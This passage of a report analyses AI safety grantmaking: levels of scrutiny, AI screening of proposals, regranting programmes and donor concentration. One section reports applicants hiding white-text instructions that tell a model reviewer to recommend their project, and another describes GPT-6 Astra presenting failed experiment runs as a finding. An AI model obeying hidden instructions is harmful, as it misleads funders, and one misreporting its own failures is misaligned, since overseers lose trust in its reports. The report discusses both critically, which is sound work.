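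The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies how foundations work, followed the recipients for three years. In the first year, 277 of the more than 700 groups it surveyed replied. Fortune (2022) reported that for nearly 90% of them, Scott's gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received, and that 73% were hiring more staff. By the end of the study, the center had surveyed 813 recipients and 243 foundation leaders, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Recipients reported stronger finances, and the problems critics had predicted had mostly not appeared. But Fortune (2025) quoted the center's warning that the full effects may take decades to understand, and groups still spending their gifts haven't yet had to operate without the money.

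The 813 recipients are about a third of those Scott supported, and they were assessing their own success. The center had also received $10 million from Scott (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022). The evidence is better on whether organisations coped with the money than on whether the gifts did more good than ordinary grants would have.

Scott's gifts also involved more checking than their reputation suggests. Scott wrote in December 2020 that a team of advisers had considered 6,490 organisations, researched 822 in depth and chosen 384. They held off on funding more than half of the 822, some for lack of evidence and others over doubts about management. Most recipients never saw this work because it happened before anyone contacted them. An AI safety funder that copied Scott would still investigate organisations in depth but would drop most of the paperwork.

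### Fast Grants

Fast Grants cut back the investigation of each application. The economist Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison of Stripe and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 to pay for research on Covid-19. Scientists could apply in under half an hour and were promised a decision within 48 hours. In a 2021 retrospective, the founders reported receiving about 4,000 serious applications in the first week, which an initial panel of about 20 reviewers had to read. Fast Grants eventually gave more than $50 million through about 260 grants, an average of roughly $190,000.

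The founders then surveyed the recipients. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Recipients who might want more money had a reason to answer favorably, though, and the survey did not measure whether the reviewers had picked the best projects.

The results of Scott's gifts and Fast Grants don't show how often light checks would let harmful AI safety projects through. A food bank that misuses a large gift mostly wastes money, but an AI safety group that accidentally speeds up dangerous research may still hire more people and report stronger finances, so it would look like a success in a survey of grantees. Fast Grants supported scientists at universities, which already had ethics and biosafety committees to review risky experiments, while many AI safety groups have nothing similar. Funding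 a harmful project is also a worse mistake if the project would not have happened without the grant.

### Matching the checks to the size and the risk

Many funders already check small grants less closely than large ones. BlueDot aims to decide on its Rapid Grants of up to $10,000 in about five working days, and may call the applicant if the request is above $5,000. Its Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 take about four weeks. A typical Coefficient investigation takes one to three months.

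But a small grant can do a lot of harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. Projects like these can be cheap, so a funder should estimate the possible harm separately from the size of the grant when it first reads an application.

| | Little plausible harm | Serious plausible harm |
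|---|---|---|
| **Small grant** | One reader decides within days | A specialist gives an opinion before any payment |
| **Large grant** | Full investigation, then quick renewals | Full investigation, a specialist's opinion and payment in stages |

Computing time for a student's experiment on a small, public model would usually belong in the top left. A plan to publish a new way to make models produce dangerous information would belong in the top right, even if it cost only $5,000.

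Funders could save time on renewals. If a group has done what it planned and asks for a similar amount, one person could approve the renewal after a short call. The funder could then select one renewal in ten at random for a full investigation. If these investigations kept finding serious problems that the calls had missed, the funder would know the calls were too light.

Some delays are unrelated to scrutiny. Coefficient Giving (2026) describes an urgent $5 million grant that its legal and grants staff moved from initial approval to payment in less than 72 hours. The median for American nonprofits in 2024 was 22 days. The order of the checks also matters. One grantmaker described looking first for whatever would lead to a refusal soonest, so that weak applicants got a quick answer and strong ones got more attention.

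### What a busy funder stops doing

When funders are short of staff time, they often close open applications first. Coefficient had hoped to keep its AI governance call open indefinitely, but warned that it might pause the call if it lacked staff to evaluate proposals. The call covered six areas, including law, international agreements and technical tools for governing AI. Applicants could spend an hour on a short expression of interest and usually hear back within a week. Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved staff to active grantmaking.

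The closure mattered most to people Coefficient didn't already know. Existing grantees could still write to their investigator, and well-known researchers could still expect a grantmaker to approach them. A lawyer with a good idea and no contacts in AI safety lost a simple way to be noticed, and lost another when the Long-Term Future Fund closed seven months later.

FAR.AI made a similar choice when it used $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support outside researchers. It explained in *Grantmaking* that its limited capacity for evaluation meant it could consider only people nominated by established experts. Nominations save time, but they favour people who already know the experts.

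Funders also tend to skip feedback. Coefficient did not plan to explain most rejections at the first stage of its governance call. Without an explanation, a rejected applicant can't tell whether to improve the plan, look for another funder or drop the idea.

Coefficient may have been right that its staff could do more good elsewhere, but keeping a smaller version of the call open would probably have taken little staff time. If 500 people sent short proposals and a grantmaker spent ten minutes on each, the first reading would take about 83 hours. Full investigations of the best ten, at 40 hours each, would take another 400, bringing the total to about a quarter of one person's working year. The main drawback is that 490 people would each have spent an hour on a proposal that was rejected after the first reading, so Coefficient would need to tell applicants in advance how low their chances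 were.

### When one more hour of checking is worth it

An investigator should continue as long as:

chance that the next hour changes the decision × loss avoided > value of the hour

An hour of an investigator's time is worth what they could achieve with it elsewhere. Coefficient says that each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, or about $5,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. If those grants do 20% more good than the next-best use of the money, an hour is worth about $1,000. Pay is a much smaller cost, at about $100 an hour for someone who earns $200,000 a year.

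Suppose a bad grant wastes half its money, and the first hour of checking has a 5% chance of changing the decision. The easiest problems turn up first, so this chance halves with every five further hours.

| | $50,000 grant | $5 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by refusing a bad grant | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Chance needed to justify another hour | 4% | 0.04% |
| Hours worth spending | 2 | 35 |

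If the funder had staff to spare and valued an hour of their time at only $100, it would be worth spending 19 hours on the smaller grant. So a funder that is short of staff is right to check small grants less than it used to, even though it will make more mistakes.

The calculation changes if the $50,000 project might do serious harm. If the harm would be as bad as wasting $5 million, a 0.02% chance of discovering it is enough to justify another hour of checking. That is half the chance needed for the ordinary $5 million grant, so the small project may deserve the longer investigation, but only if more checking could reveal the harm. If people disagree about whether a line of research will speed up AI progress, for example, another call to a former employer won't settle it, and the funder would do better to ask a specialist or refuse the grant.

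A delayed grant can lose more value than the investigator's time costs. In the middle funding forecast, a dollar granted in 2026 does about 2.2 times as much good as one granted a year later, so a grant loses about 1.5% of its value each week it waits. For a $5 million grant, that is $75,000 a week, while all 35 hours of checking cost only $35,000. Spreading those hours over eight weeks instead of one therefore loses about $500,000 in value. Some of the wait is unavoidable, because referees and applicants take time to reply. But an investigator working on eight large grants at once could finish most of them sooner by taking them one or two at a time.

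## Using AI to screen and assess proposals

Funders can also save investigators time by giving some of their work to language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can gather facts about applicants, summarise proposals, screen out weak applications, score the rest or even decide which to fund. Mistakes become harder to catch as the model takes on more of the decision. An investigator who doubts a summary can check it against the proposal, but if a model rejects a good application, a person may never see it.

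### What funders use AI for now

SFF gave its evaluators AI tools in 2026. Mowshowitz, a fourth-time evaluator, says the tools helped a lot but doesn't say what they did. SFF asks evaluators for 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes for each of the more than 200 applications left after the first filter. Mowshowitz again felt rushed, and thought better software and more use of AI could have saved much more time. The first filter relies on Speculation Grants, which are preliminary awards, rather than on a model's score. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win one.

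Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, describes its AI review system in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. AI agents review the literature around each proposal and assess the proposal from an academic's and a practitioner's point of view. Another agent then compares proposals in pairs, making more than a thousand comparisons. A formula from chess turns the results into a ranking, with more credit for beating a highly rated proposal. Ranking a year's applications, usually just over 70, took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first review. The agents' reports also helped staff choose expert reviewers and prepare interview questions. Applicants can opt out, and people still review every proposal.

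The Spanish foundation la Caixa goes further and uses a model to help reject applications. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) explain in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that two experts briefly look at the proposals with the lowest AI scores. If both agree that a proposal is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This has reduced the number of reviews only slightly.

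None of these funders lets a model make the final decision.

### Agreement with human reviewers

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on the main sections of 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. Its scores were too high and similar for most proposals, so the researchers used only its ranking, which had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If the reviewers were right, someone using the model to pick the better of two proposals would choose correctly 57% to 61% of the time.

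The model agreed only weakly with individual reviewers, but the reviewers did not agree much with each other either. The correlation averaged 0.24 between two reviewers and 0.19 between the model and one reviewer, so the model was nearly as good as an extra reviewer. The gap was much larger for the panels that compared the shortlisted proposals, where the correlation was 0.38 between two panel members but only 0.14 between the model and one panel member. Some of the panel members' agreement may have come from reading the same reviews first.

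The research councils' confidentiality rules required the researchers to use models that run offline. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a funder willing to send proposals to an AI company could probably achieve better results than these.

Sandström and Thelwall tested the same model on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it was given only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it was given the whole proposal. The sample is too small to be sure that the difference is real, but the model may have been responding mainly to the topic and general approach.

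*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested attention to detail more directly by adding 42 kinds of flaw, such as an inflated budget or an impossible timetable, to six real proposals. A small OpenAI model detected 21% of the flaws overall. It detected 29% when it reviewed one section at a time and 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. It also detected 17% when asked to play five different experts and then combine their opinions, which used much more computing time.

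Whether a model can predict a project's results matters more than whether it agrees with reviewers, but few researchers have tested this. One test used proposals from scientists requesting time on a large laboratory's equipment. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports no statistical difference between AI and human rankings in identifying proposals with high publication potential. This finding may not apply to AI safety, because projects vary much more than experiments on the same equipment and a reduction in risk is harder to predict than a publication.

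Stanford Impact Labs also tested its system on more than 200 past applications and found that the system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the projects that were eventually funded. This is fairly impressive because the reviewers had helped decide which projects reached the final stage. But the model's training data may have included news of who won, and nobody checked whether the funded projects did better than the others.

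A 2025 trial at ICLR, the machine learning conference discussed earlier, used AI to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. Sandström and Thelwall report that 27% of reviewers who accepted the suggestions changed their reviews. A funder could similarly ask a model to point out unsupported claims in investigators' write-ups before a manager reads them.

### When a screen is worth using

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, of which 50 are worth funding. An AI screen removes 500 applications and wrongly drops 10% of the good ones, so the funder saves 500 reviews and loses five good projects. A lottery that removed 500 would lose 25. The screen is worth using if:

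reviews saved per good project lost × cost of a review > extra value of a good project

The extra value is how much more good the project would do than the next-best use of the same money.

Real screens can make many more mistakes. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two screens on 959 proposals to an Indian government programme. Of the 323 proposals that a committee had kept for expert review, a language model rejected 175 and a simple set of keyword rules rejected 68. The researchers did not name the model and gave it only the proposals' objectives and strict rules for exclusion, so a better design might have done much better. The table applies both screens' error rates to the 1,000 applications. It also shows a screen with the correlation of 0.26 from the British study, assuming that scores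 and quality follow a bell curve.

| Screen | Applications removed | Good projects lost | Reviews saved per good project lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| Lottery | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| Model with a correlation of 0.26 | 500 | 15 | 34 |
| Indian keyword rules | 789 | 11 | 75 |
| Indian language model | 834 | 27 | 31 |

A model would need a correlation of about 0.54 to lose only five good projects. The British model may be closer to this than it looks, because some of its disagreement with the reviewers came from their own inconsistency. If its correlation with true quality was nearer 0.37, it would lose about ten.

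At the earlier value of $1,000 per hour of a grantmaker's time, a ten-minute first reading costs about $170. The screen in the example saves about $17,000 of staff time for each good project it loses. If a good project does 20% more good than the next-best use of the money, losing a $50,000 grant costs $10,000, so the screen is worthwhile for grants of that size. It isn't worthwhile for $5 million grants, because losing one costs $1 million. With a correlation of 0.26, the saving falls to about $5,700, and the screen isn't worthwhile even for $50,000 grants.

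A screen is more attractive when reviews take longer. If each review took three and a half hours, the Long-Term Future Fund's average, the screen in the example would save $350,000 for each good project lost. But that average includes long investigations of strong applicants, while a screen mostly removes weak applications, which an experienced reader can often reject in minutes.

The loss could also be much larger if a few projects matter far more than the others. In the earlier example with ten exceptional proposals among 1,000, dropping one of the ten would lose more value than dropping all 990 ordinary proposals.

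A person could check every application the model rejects, as at la Caixa, but spending ten minutes on each of 500 would use up all the time saved by skipping first readings. Checking a random 50 would take only about eight hours, but that sample would contain only 0.5 good projects on average, so finding none would be little evidence that the screen works. A funder would learn more by first testing the screen on old applications that staff had assessed.

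The safest use of a weak model is to rank applications. If investigators start with the highest-ranked applications but still read all of them, most strong applicants get an answer sooner and the model can't reject anyone.

### Applications written for a model

Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants who know a model will read their proposals have a reason to write for it. They can ask a similar model to score twenty drafts and submit the one that scores highest. AI may also be good at helping them write drafts that score well. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if it isn't what the user wanted.

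A dishonest applicant can also hide instructions in the file, for example in white text on a white page, telling the model to recommend the project. A funder can block the simplest forms of this trick by giving the model only the text that a person can see. Flattery and exaggeration in the visible text are harder to remove.

Models may also favour writing like their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work done at Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. If the same happens with proposals, an applicant who writes without AI could lose to a weaker applicant who uses the same model as the funder.

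AI reviewers may also miss unclear writing. The reviews that Thorne and colleagues tested caught only 6% of the clarity flaws and none of the unexplained abbreviations. The researchers think the models inferred the missing meaning from context. A human reviewer might take a vague method as a sign that the applicant hasn't thought it through, while a model may fill in a sensible method and credit the applicant with it.

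Polished writing is now a weaker sign of good research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies. In a blind comparison, these studies scored higher than human papers for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. AI reviewers that read only the text also missed flaws that running the code revealed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that one AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. A funder assessing a research group could ask for the code behind its earlier results and have an AI agent run it.

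AI also makes it easier to apply. Thorne and colleagues report that applications to Britain's main public research funder have nearly doubled since 2017, while the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%. Some of that growth came before chatbots, so AI can't explain all of it. The funder lets applicants use AI to help write proposals but doesn't let reviewers use it to assess them. Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* reports that his smaller programme received 654 applications for 42 grants, and that some good ideas went unfunded because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. It also reports that a few applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", a term for delusions that chatbots reinforce.

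Some funders limit submissions. In September 2025 the NIH began accepting no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, partly because AI had made it easy to send many. This stops one person from flooding the NIH with proposals, but not a surge of new applicants. Lightcone Commons uses a short application instead. Mowshowitz says that it has only four required questions and that evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. A short form leaves less for AI to write, so evaluators have to rely more on an applicant's past work and references.

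### Judging people and new ideas

Models have done badly at even the simplest part of judging whether someone can carry out a plan. When Thorne and colleagues removed important people from proposals or weakened the evidence of their skills, the AI reviews clearly identified the problem in only 75 of 889 cases.

Newer models would probably do better, but their judgement is still uneven. In Hong's tests from November 2026, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer,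 then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A grantmaker has to notice mistakes like this in other people's plans.

In the October tests, AI also did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. None of the tasks involved choosing grants, but the results suggest that a funder can rely on AI more for checking a budget than for deciding whether a strange idea is good. Thelwall and colleagues expect human experts to be more open than AI to proposals about new problems. AI reviewers gave the 936 agents' studies lower marks for novelty than human papers, so they can recognise some unoriginal work, but it is much harder to recognise a good idea that looks unlike anything already funded.

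If several funders used the same model, they could all reject the same unusual applicant. Human reviewers disagree so often that someone turned down by one has a reasonable chance with another. AI safety funders also have to consider who made the model, because many of their applicants study, criticise or lobby against the leading AI companies. A funder could compare how different companies' models score proposals from these applicants, and have a person read any for which the scores conflict.

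AI models can't consider information that nobody has written down, such as a former colleague's private warning about a founder. AI can suggest whom to call and what to ask, but the person called still has to trust the caller enough to answer frankly. Applicants also have to trust the grantmaker before they will admit that a project is in trouble or agree to change its plan.

An investigator also has a track record and will have to answer for mistakes. A funder could build a track record for a model by comparing its scores with the grants' later results. But AI companies replace their models every few months, long before those results are known, so the funder would usually be relying on a newer model than the one it had tested.

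## Giving budgets to independent regrantors

A funder can give budgets to the people it would otherwise ask for references, such as an applicant's former teachers and colleagues, and let them make grants on their own judgement. People who give away a funder's money this way are called regrantors.

### From one budget to the next

The funder first has to choose the regrantors. Manifund, which has run a regranting programme in AI safety since 2023, looks for people who have a record of spotting good projects early, hear about new ones through their ordinary work, and can spare at least five hours a month. It mostly avoids people who can already get a large funder to back their ideas. The Future Fund, which FTX's founder financed, invited about 20 people to a pilot in February 2022 and then opened the role to applications and nominations.

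Each regrantor gets a budget. Manifund's budgets have ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. The Future Fund's ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and its regrantors had to use them within six months. A regrantor finds a project, agrees on a sum with the people running it, and recommends the grant to the parent fund.

The parent fund checks a regrant much less than it would a grant of its own. The Future Fund screened mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with its charitable status, and left the regrantor to judge the project's merit. It usually answered within 72 hours. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors often. It looks more closely at projects a regrantor is involved in, and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries.

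Regrantors who do well get more money. Manifund raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each within weeks of starting, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. The Future Fund gave more money to its most active regrantors. It also paid all its regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, based partly on whether it later chose to fund the same projects itself. Neither funder could have known so early how the projects would turn out, so both were rewarding grants that looked good to their own staff.

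### The Future Fund's trial

The largest trial of regranting, run by the Future Fund, lasted about eight months. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund had recruited more than 100 regrantors. It had set aside over $100 million for them and for a second group, who could recommend grants but had no budget. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth $11 million, were for AI.

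Most of the money went to a few large projects. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 totaled $23 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totaled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

The fund's staff thought the regrants were about as good as its other grants, and that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call that had drawn over 1,700 applications. They would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects, but said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the regrantors added a lot by finding projects and rather less by seeing merit that the staff would have missed.

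The programme's designers wrote this review a few months after the programme began, and they said it was too early to judge several of the results. They had randomly assigned some participants to the two groups, which might have shown whether people make better grants when they have their own budget. They planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November.

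### What Manifund's regrantors have funded

Manifund's programme is much smaller, and it is much easier to inspect because it publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $5.1 million in 331 grants since 2023. In the 2025 regranting cycle, which ran for fifteen months to June 2026, regrantors gave $2.0 million in 146 grants, ranging from $50 to $200,000. Manifund also reported a total of $6 million in 234 grants for 2025, but that includes money other donors sent through its site.

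Manifund asks its regrantors to make grants that are local, small and fast. Many grants fit that description, such as $500 for a conference trip, but eight projects received more than half of the money. The largest sum, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle superintelligent AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $135,000. One of its four backers, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it about half of his remaining budget, while noting that it wasn't the kind of thing he had meant to fund.

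The best-known success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving described earlier. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the early grants like shares in a start-up and calculates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, which is 53 times the original amount and more than the programme has spent in total.

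That figure measures how much another funder later paid, and is weak evidence that anyone is safer. Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere, as Richardson accepts in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund. In that case, the grants let Timaeus start several months earlier. Hoogland also thinks that the regrantors' public backing helped Timaeus win later grants, so those grants are only partly an independent check on the regrantors' opinion.

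A smaller grant makes a better case for regranting. In 2023 Joel Becker offered Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of research when Long was about to spend that time applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare. A large funder probably wouldn't have investigated a $7,200 grant, and Long hadn't asked anyone for the money.

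Richardson also names three grants that suited the programme badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential test of AI abilities, which Richardson feared might help companies build more capable models. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the organisation he directs, and disputed being on the list. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its managers. Gleave stands by the grant. In all three cases, one busy person gave a large sum to an organisation that other funders already knew. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen admitted in the same piece that famous, busy regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money.

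### A one-person fund, rapid grants and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works much like a single regrantor with a very large budget. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* reports that Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, has run the fund since September 2023 and pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that it has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants. If the fund gives $40 million in 2026, as expected, its one grantmaker will direct about four times Coefficient's average of just over $10 million per person. Donors are relying almost entirely on one person's judgement, and the fund doesn't seem to have published an evaluation.

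BlueDot Impact's own staff decide on its grants, but it has the same advantage of knowing people early, because it teaches courses on AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes its first 77 rapid grants, worth just over $50,000, which went mostly to participants and facilitators who needed computing time. BlueDot sometimes approached people about work they were already doing and suggested they apply. The limit on a rapid grant has since risen to $20,000, and BlueDot Impact's *Grants* now reports 1,359 awards worth $4.3 million. Another 84 people have received $5.3 million to move full time into AI safety or biosecurity.

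The Long-Term Future Fund served the same kind of applicant for nine years, relying mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research. EA Funds, which housed it, reports that it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. *A qualitative case for LTFF* argues that many people now working on catastrophic risks owe much of their start to the fund. It invites readers to search for the fund's name alongside the names of people they respect, a method that mostly turns up successes.

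Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that its managers had found more valuable uses for their time. The grants Parikh liked best were often the hardest to make legally, because they went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, so Parikh had begun to avoid some of them. Parikh also doubts that a lack of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thinks the field more urgently needs to get better at noticing and acting on important considerations that others have missed.

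The managers are sending up to three quarters of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, along with almost all the applications that applicants agreed to share. The rest, about $1 million, goes to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

| Programme | Grants | Total | Average grant | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
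| Future Fund regrantors, to June 2022 | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | Staff review after a few months |
| Manifund regrantors, 2023 to June 2026 | 331 | $5.1M | $15,000 | Staff reviews of selected grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, since 2023 | over 150 | over $30M raised | $100,000 for 46 grants made through Manifund | None known |
| BlueDot rapid grants | 1,359 | $4.3M | $3,200 | None known |
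| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026 | over 820 | just under $35M | $43,000 | Outside review of 23 grants |

### Depending on one donor

Even if regrantors choose no better than Coefficient's staff, they could be useful because they choose differently. According to Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety around the start of 2025 came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures.

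Good Ventures had also stopped funding some categories of work. Todd's list includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and the rationalist community around LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want its money because they feared looking like tools of an American funder. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that in one SFF round they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants.

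*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A group that Coefficient turns down may have to close even if the decision was a mistake, and groups that want its money have a reason to plan work it likes. On the totals given earlier, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the field's funding in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Dependence on Moskovitz has fallen less, because he now also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons.

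Coefficient Giving wants more large donors. It says the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some good organisations. But Coefficient is trying to attract donors, and it is comparing opportunities it selected for them with the least valuable grants Good Ventures makes. Donors who follow its recommendations add a new source of money but still rely on Coefficient's judgment.

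Some of the gaps are legal. American foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and neither can regrantors who spend a charity's money. The law also greatly restricts foundations' support for lobbying. Individuals can give their own money to campaigns, without a tax deduction, but not money they have put into a donor-advised fund. Most of these funds pay only established charities, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. An Anthropic employee who wants to support political work therefore has to decide how much to keep before donating their shares.

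### When the donors work for AI companies

New donors could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on AI companies. Critics expect people whose wealth comes from Anthropic to prefer technical research to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. That preference could be sincere, since someone who thought Anthropic was making the world much more dangerous would probably have left the company.

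Reviews of Anthropic's own safety are the most awkward case. According to Transformer, the company's February 2026 safety policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and led the policy's rewrite, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, more broadly accuses Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and says this is why it refuses to fund her group. Coefficient turns down many groups, so the refusal alone doesn't show that she is right about the motive.

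Manifund replies that employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and that many of its best regrantors have been such employees. One of its early grants supports both sides of the argument. In 2023 Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both work at Anthropic, and a third regrantor gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and has since tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI. The two Anthropic employees were willing to fund scrutiny of their industry, but they also helped choose who would carry it out. That money came from Manifund's donors. In 2026 Manifund is asking AI company staff to fund part of their own regranting budgets, so the same person may be donor, evaluator and employee.

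Regrantors have made only small grants to the industry's opponents. Becker, who has since joined Anthropic, gave Elmore $2,500 to organise support for a moratorium on frontier AI. In the 2025 cycle, a regrantor gave $5,000 to Evitable, another group that Transformer described as unlikely to get much Anthropic money. By comparison, Forethought received $300,000 in the same cycle from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic alone.

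Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares, which removes their most direct financial stake, though they still have the job and the friendships. Manifund also lets large donors nominate a regrantor, so an Anthropic employee could hand decisions about funding advocacy and outside reviews to someone with no ties to the industry.

However, this separation has to last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for an AI Safety Fund administered by the independent Meridian Institute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, and the forum, which those four companies founded, has managed the fund directly since then.

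### Ten funders and one harmful project

The more people can fund a project alone, the more likely it is that one of them will fund something harmful by mistake. This is the unilateralist's curse. If each of *n* funders independently has a chance *p* of wrongly backing a project, then:

chance that at least one backs it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten funders each have a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 35 funders, the number of people on Manifund's list of possible regrantors for 2026, the chance is 83%. The grant to Epoch shows how this could happen. Well-informed people disagree about whether such tests speed up dangerous research, but it took only one person who thought the project worthwhile to fund it.

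Real funders talk to one another and share many assumptions, which weakens the curse. If ten funders all follow one shared opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, the correlation between any two of them is 0.5 and the chance falls to 23%. If they always agree, it returns to 5%, but then they all reject a good project that one of them misunderstands. The table adds a good but unusual project that each funder has a 30% chance of recognising.

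| | Harmful project gets funded | Good, unusual project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 30% |
| Ten independent funders | 40% | 97% |
| Ten funders, correlation of 0.5 | 23% | 64% |
| Ten independent funders, two must agree | 9% | 85% |
| Ten funders, correlation of 0.5, two must agree | 7% | 58% |

Requiring a second supporter seems worthwhile when the funders are independent, because it removes more than three quarters of the risk and loses about an eighth of the good projects. If there are four good, unusual proposals for every harmful one, the rule is worthwhile when a harmful project does more than about one and a half times as much damage as a good project does good. Harm on that scale is easy to imagine in AI safety.

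A rule that lets any funder veto a grant would block many good projects. If each of the nine other funders has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, it will avoid a veto only 63% of the time. The most nervous funder then decides, just as the most optimistic one does when nobody can object. Giving a veto only to the parent fund blocks fewer good projects, though the Future Fund's staff admitted that their screening may have blocked some worthwhile grants when they were unsure about the risks.

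Two of the regrantors who backed Timaeus did so after seeing Hubinger's endorsement, so their opinions weren't independent of his. A parent fund could avoid this by asking a second regrantor for an opinion before sharing the first one's. If it did this only for projects that might do serious harm, most grants would go out as quickly as before. Consultation can also be quick. The Future Fund once approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for a law student to choose biosecurity policy over a job at a law firm.

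Manifund's regrantors may be less independent than one would expect from their number. Of the 35 people in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, at least 19 had already been its regrantors or grantees, and six worked at Anthropic. Only one was listed under the heading for people with unusual networks, though Manifund said it wanted more such people. Such a group may be less likely than 35 strangers to fund a harmful project, but its members are also more likely to overlook the same good projects.

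### Friends, repeated requests and paperwork

Regrantors are meant to fund people they know, which can also lead them to favour friends. Hubinger knew what Hoogland could do because he had mentored him. An outsider can't easily tell such a grant from favouritism without reading the reasons for it and waiting for the results. Manifund publishes names, sums and explanations, and some regrantors disclose their ties to a grantee there. The Future Fund decided not to publish its list of regrantors, which spared them from being courted by people they met but made favouritism harder to notice.

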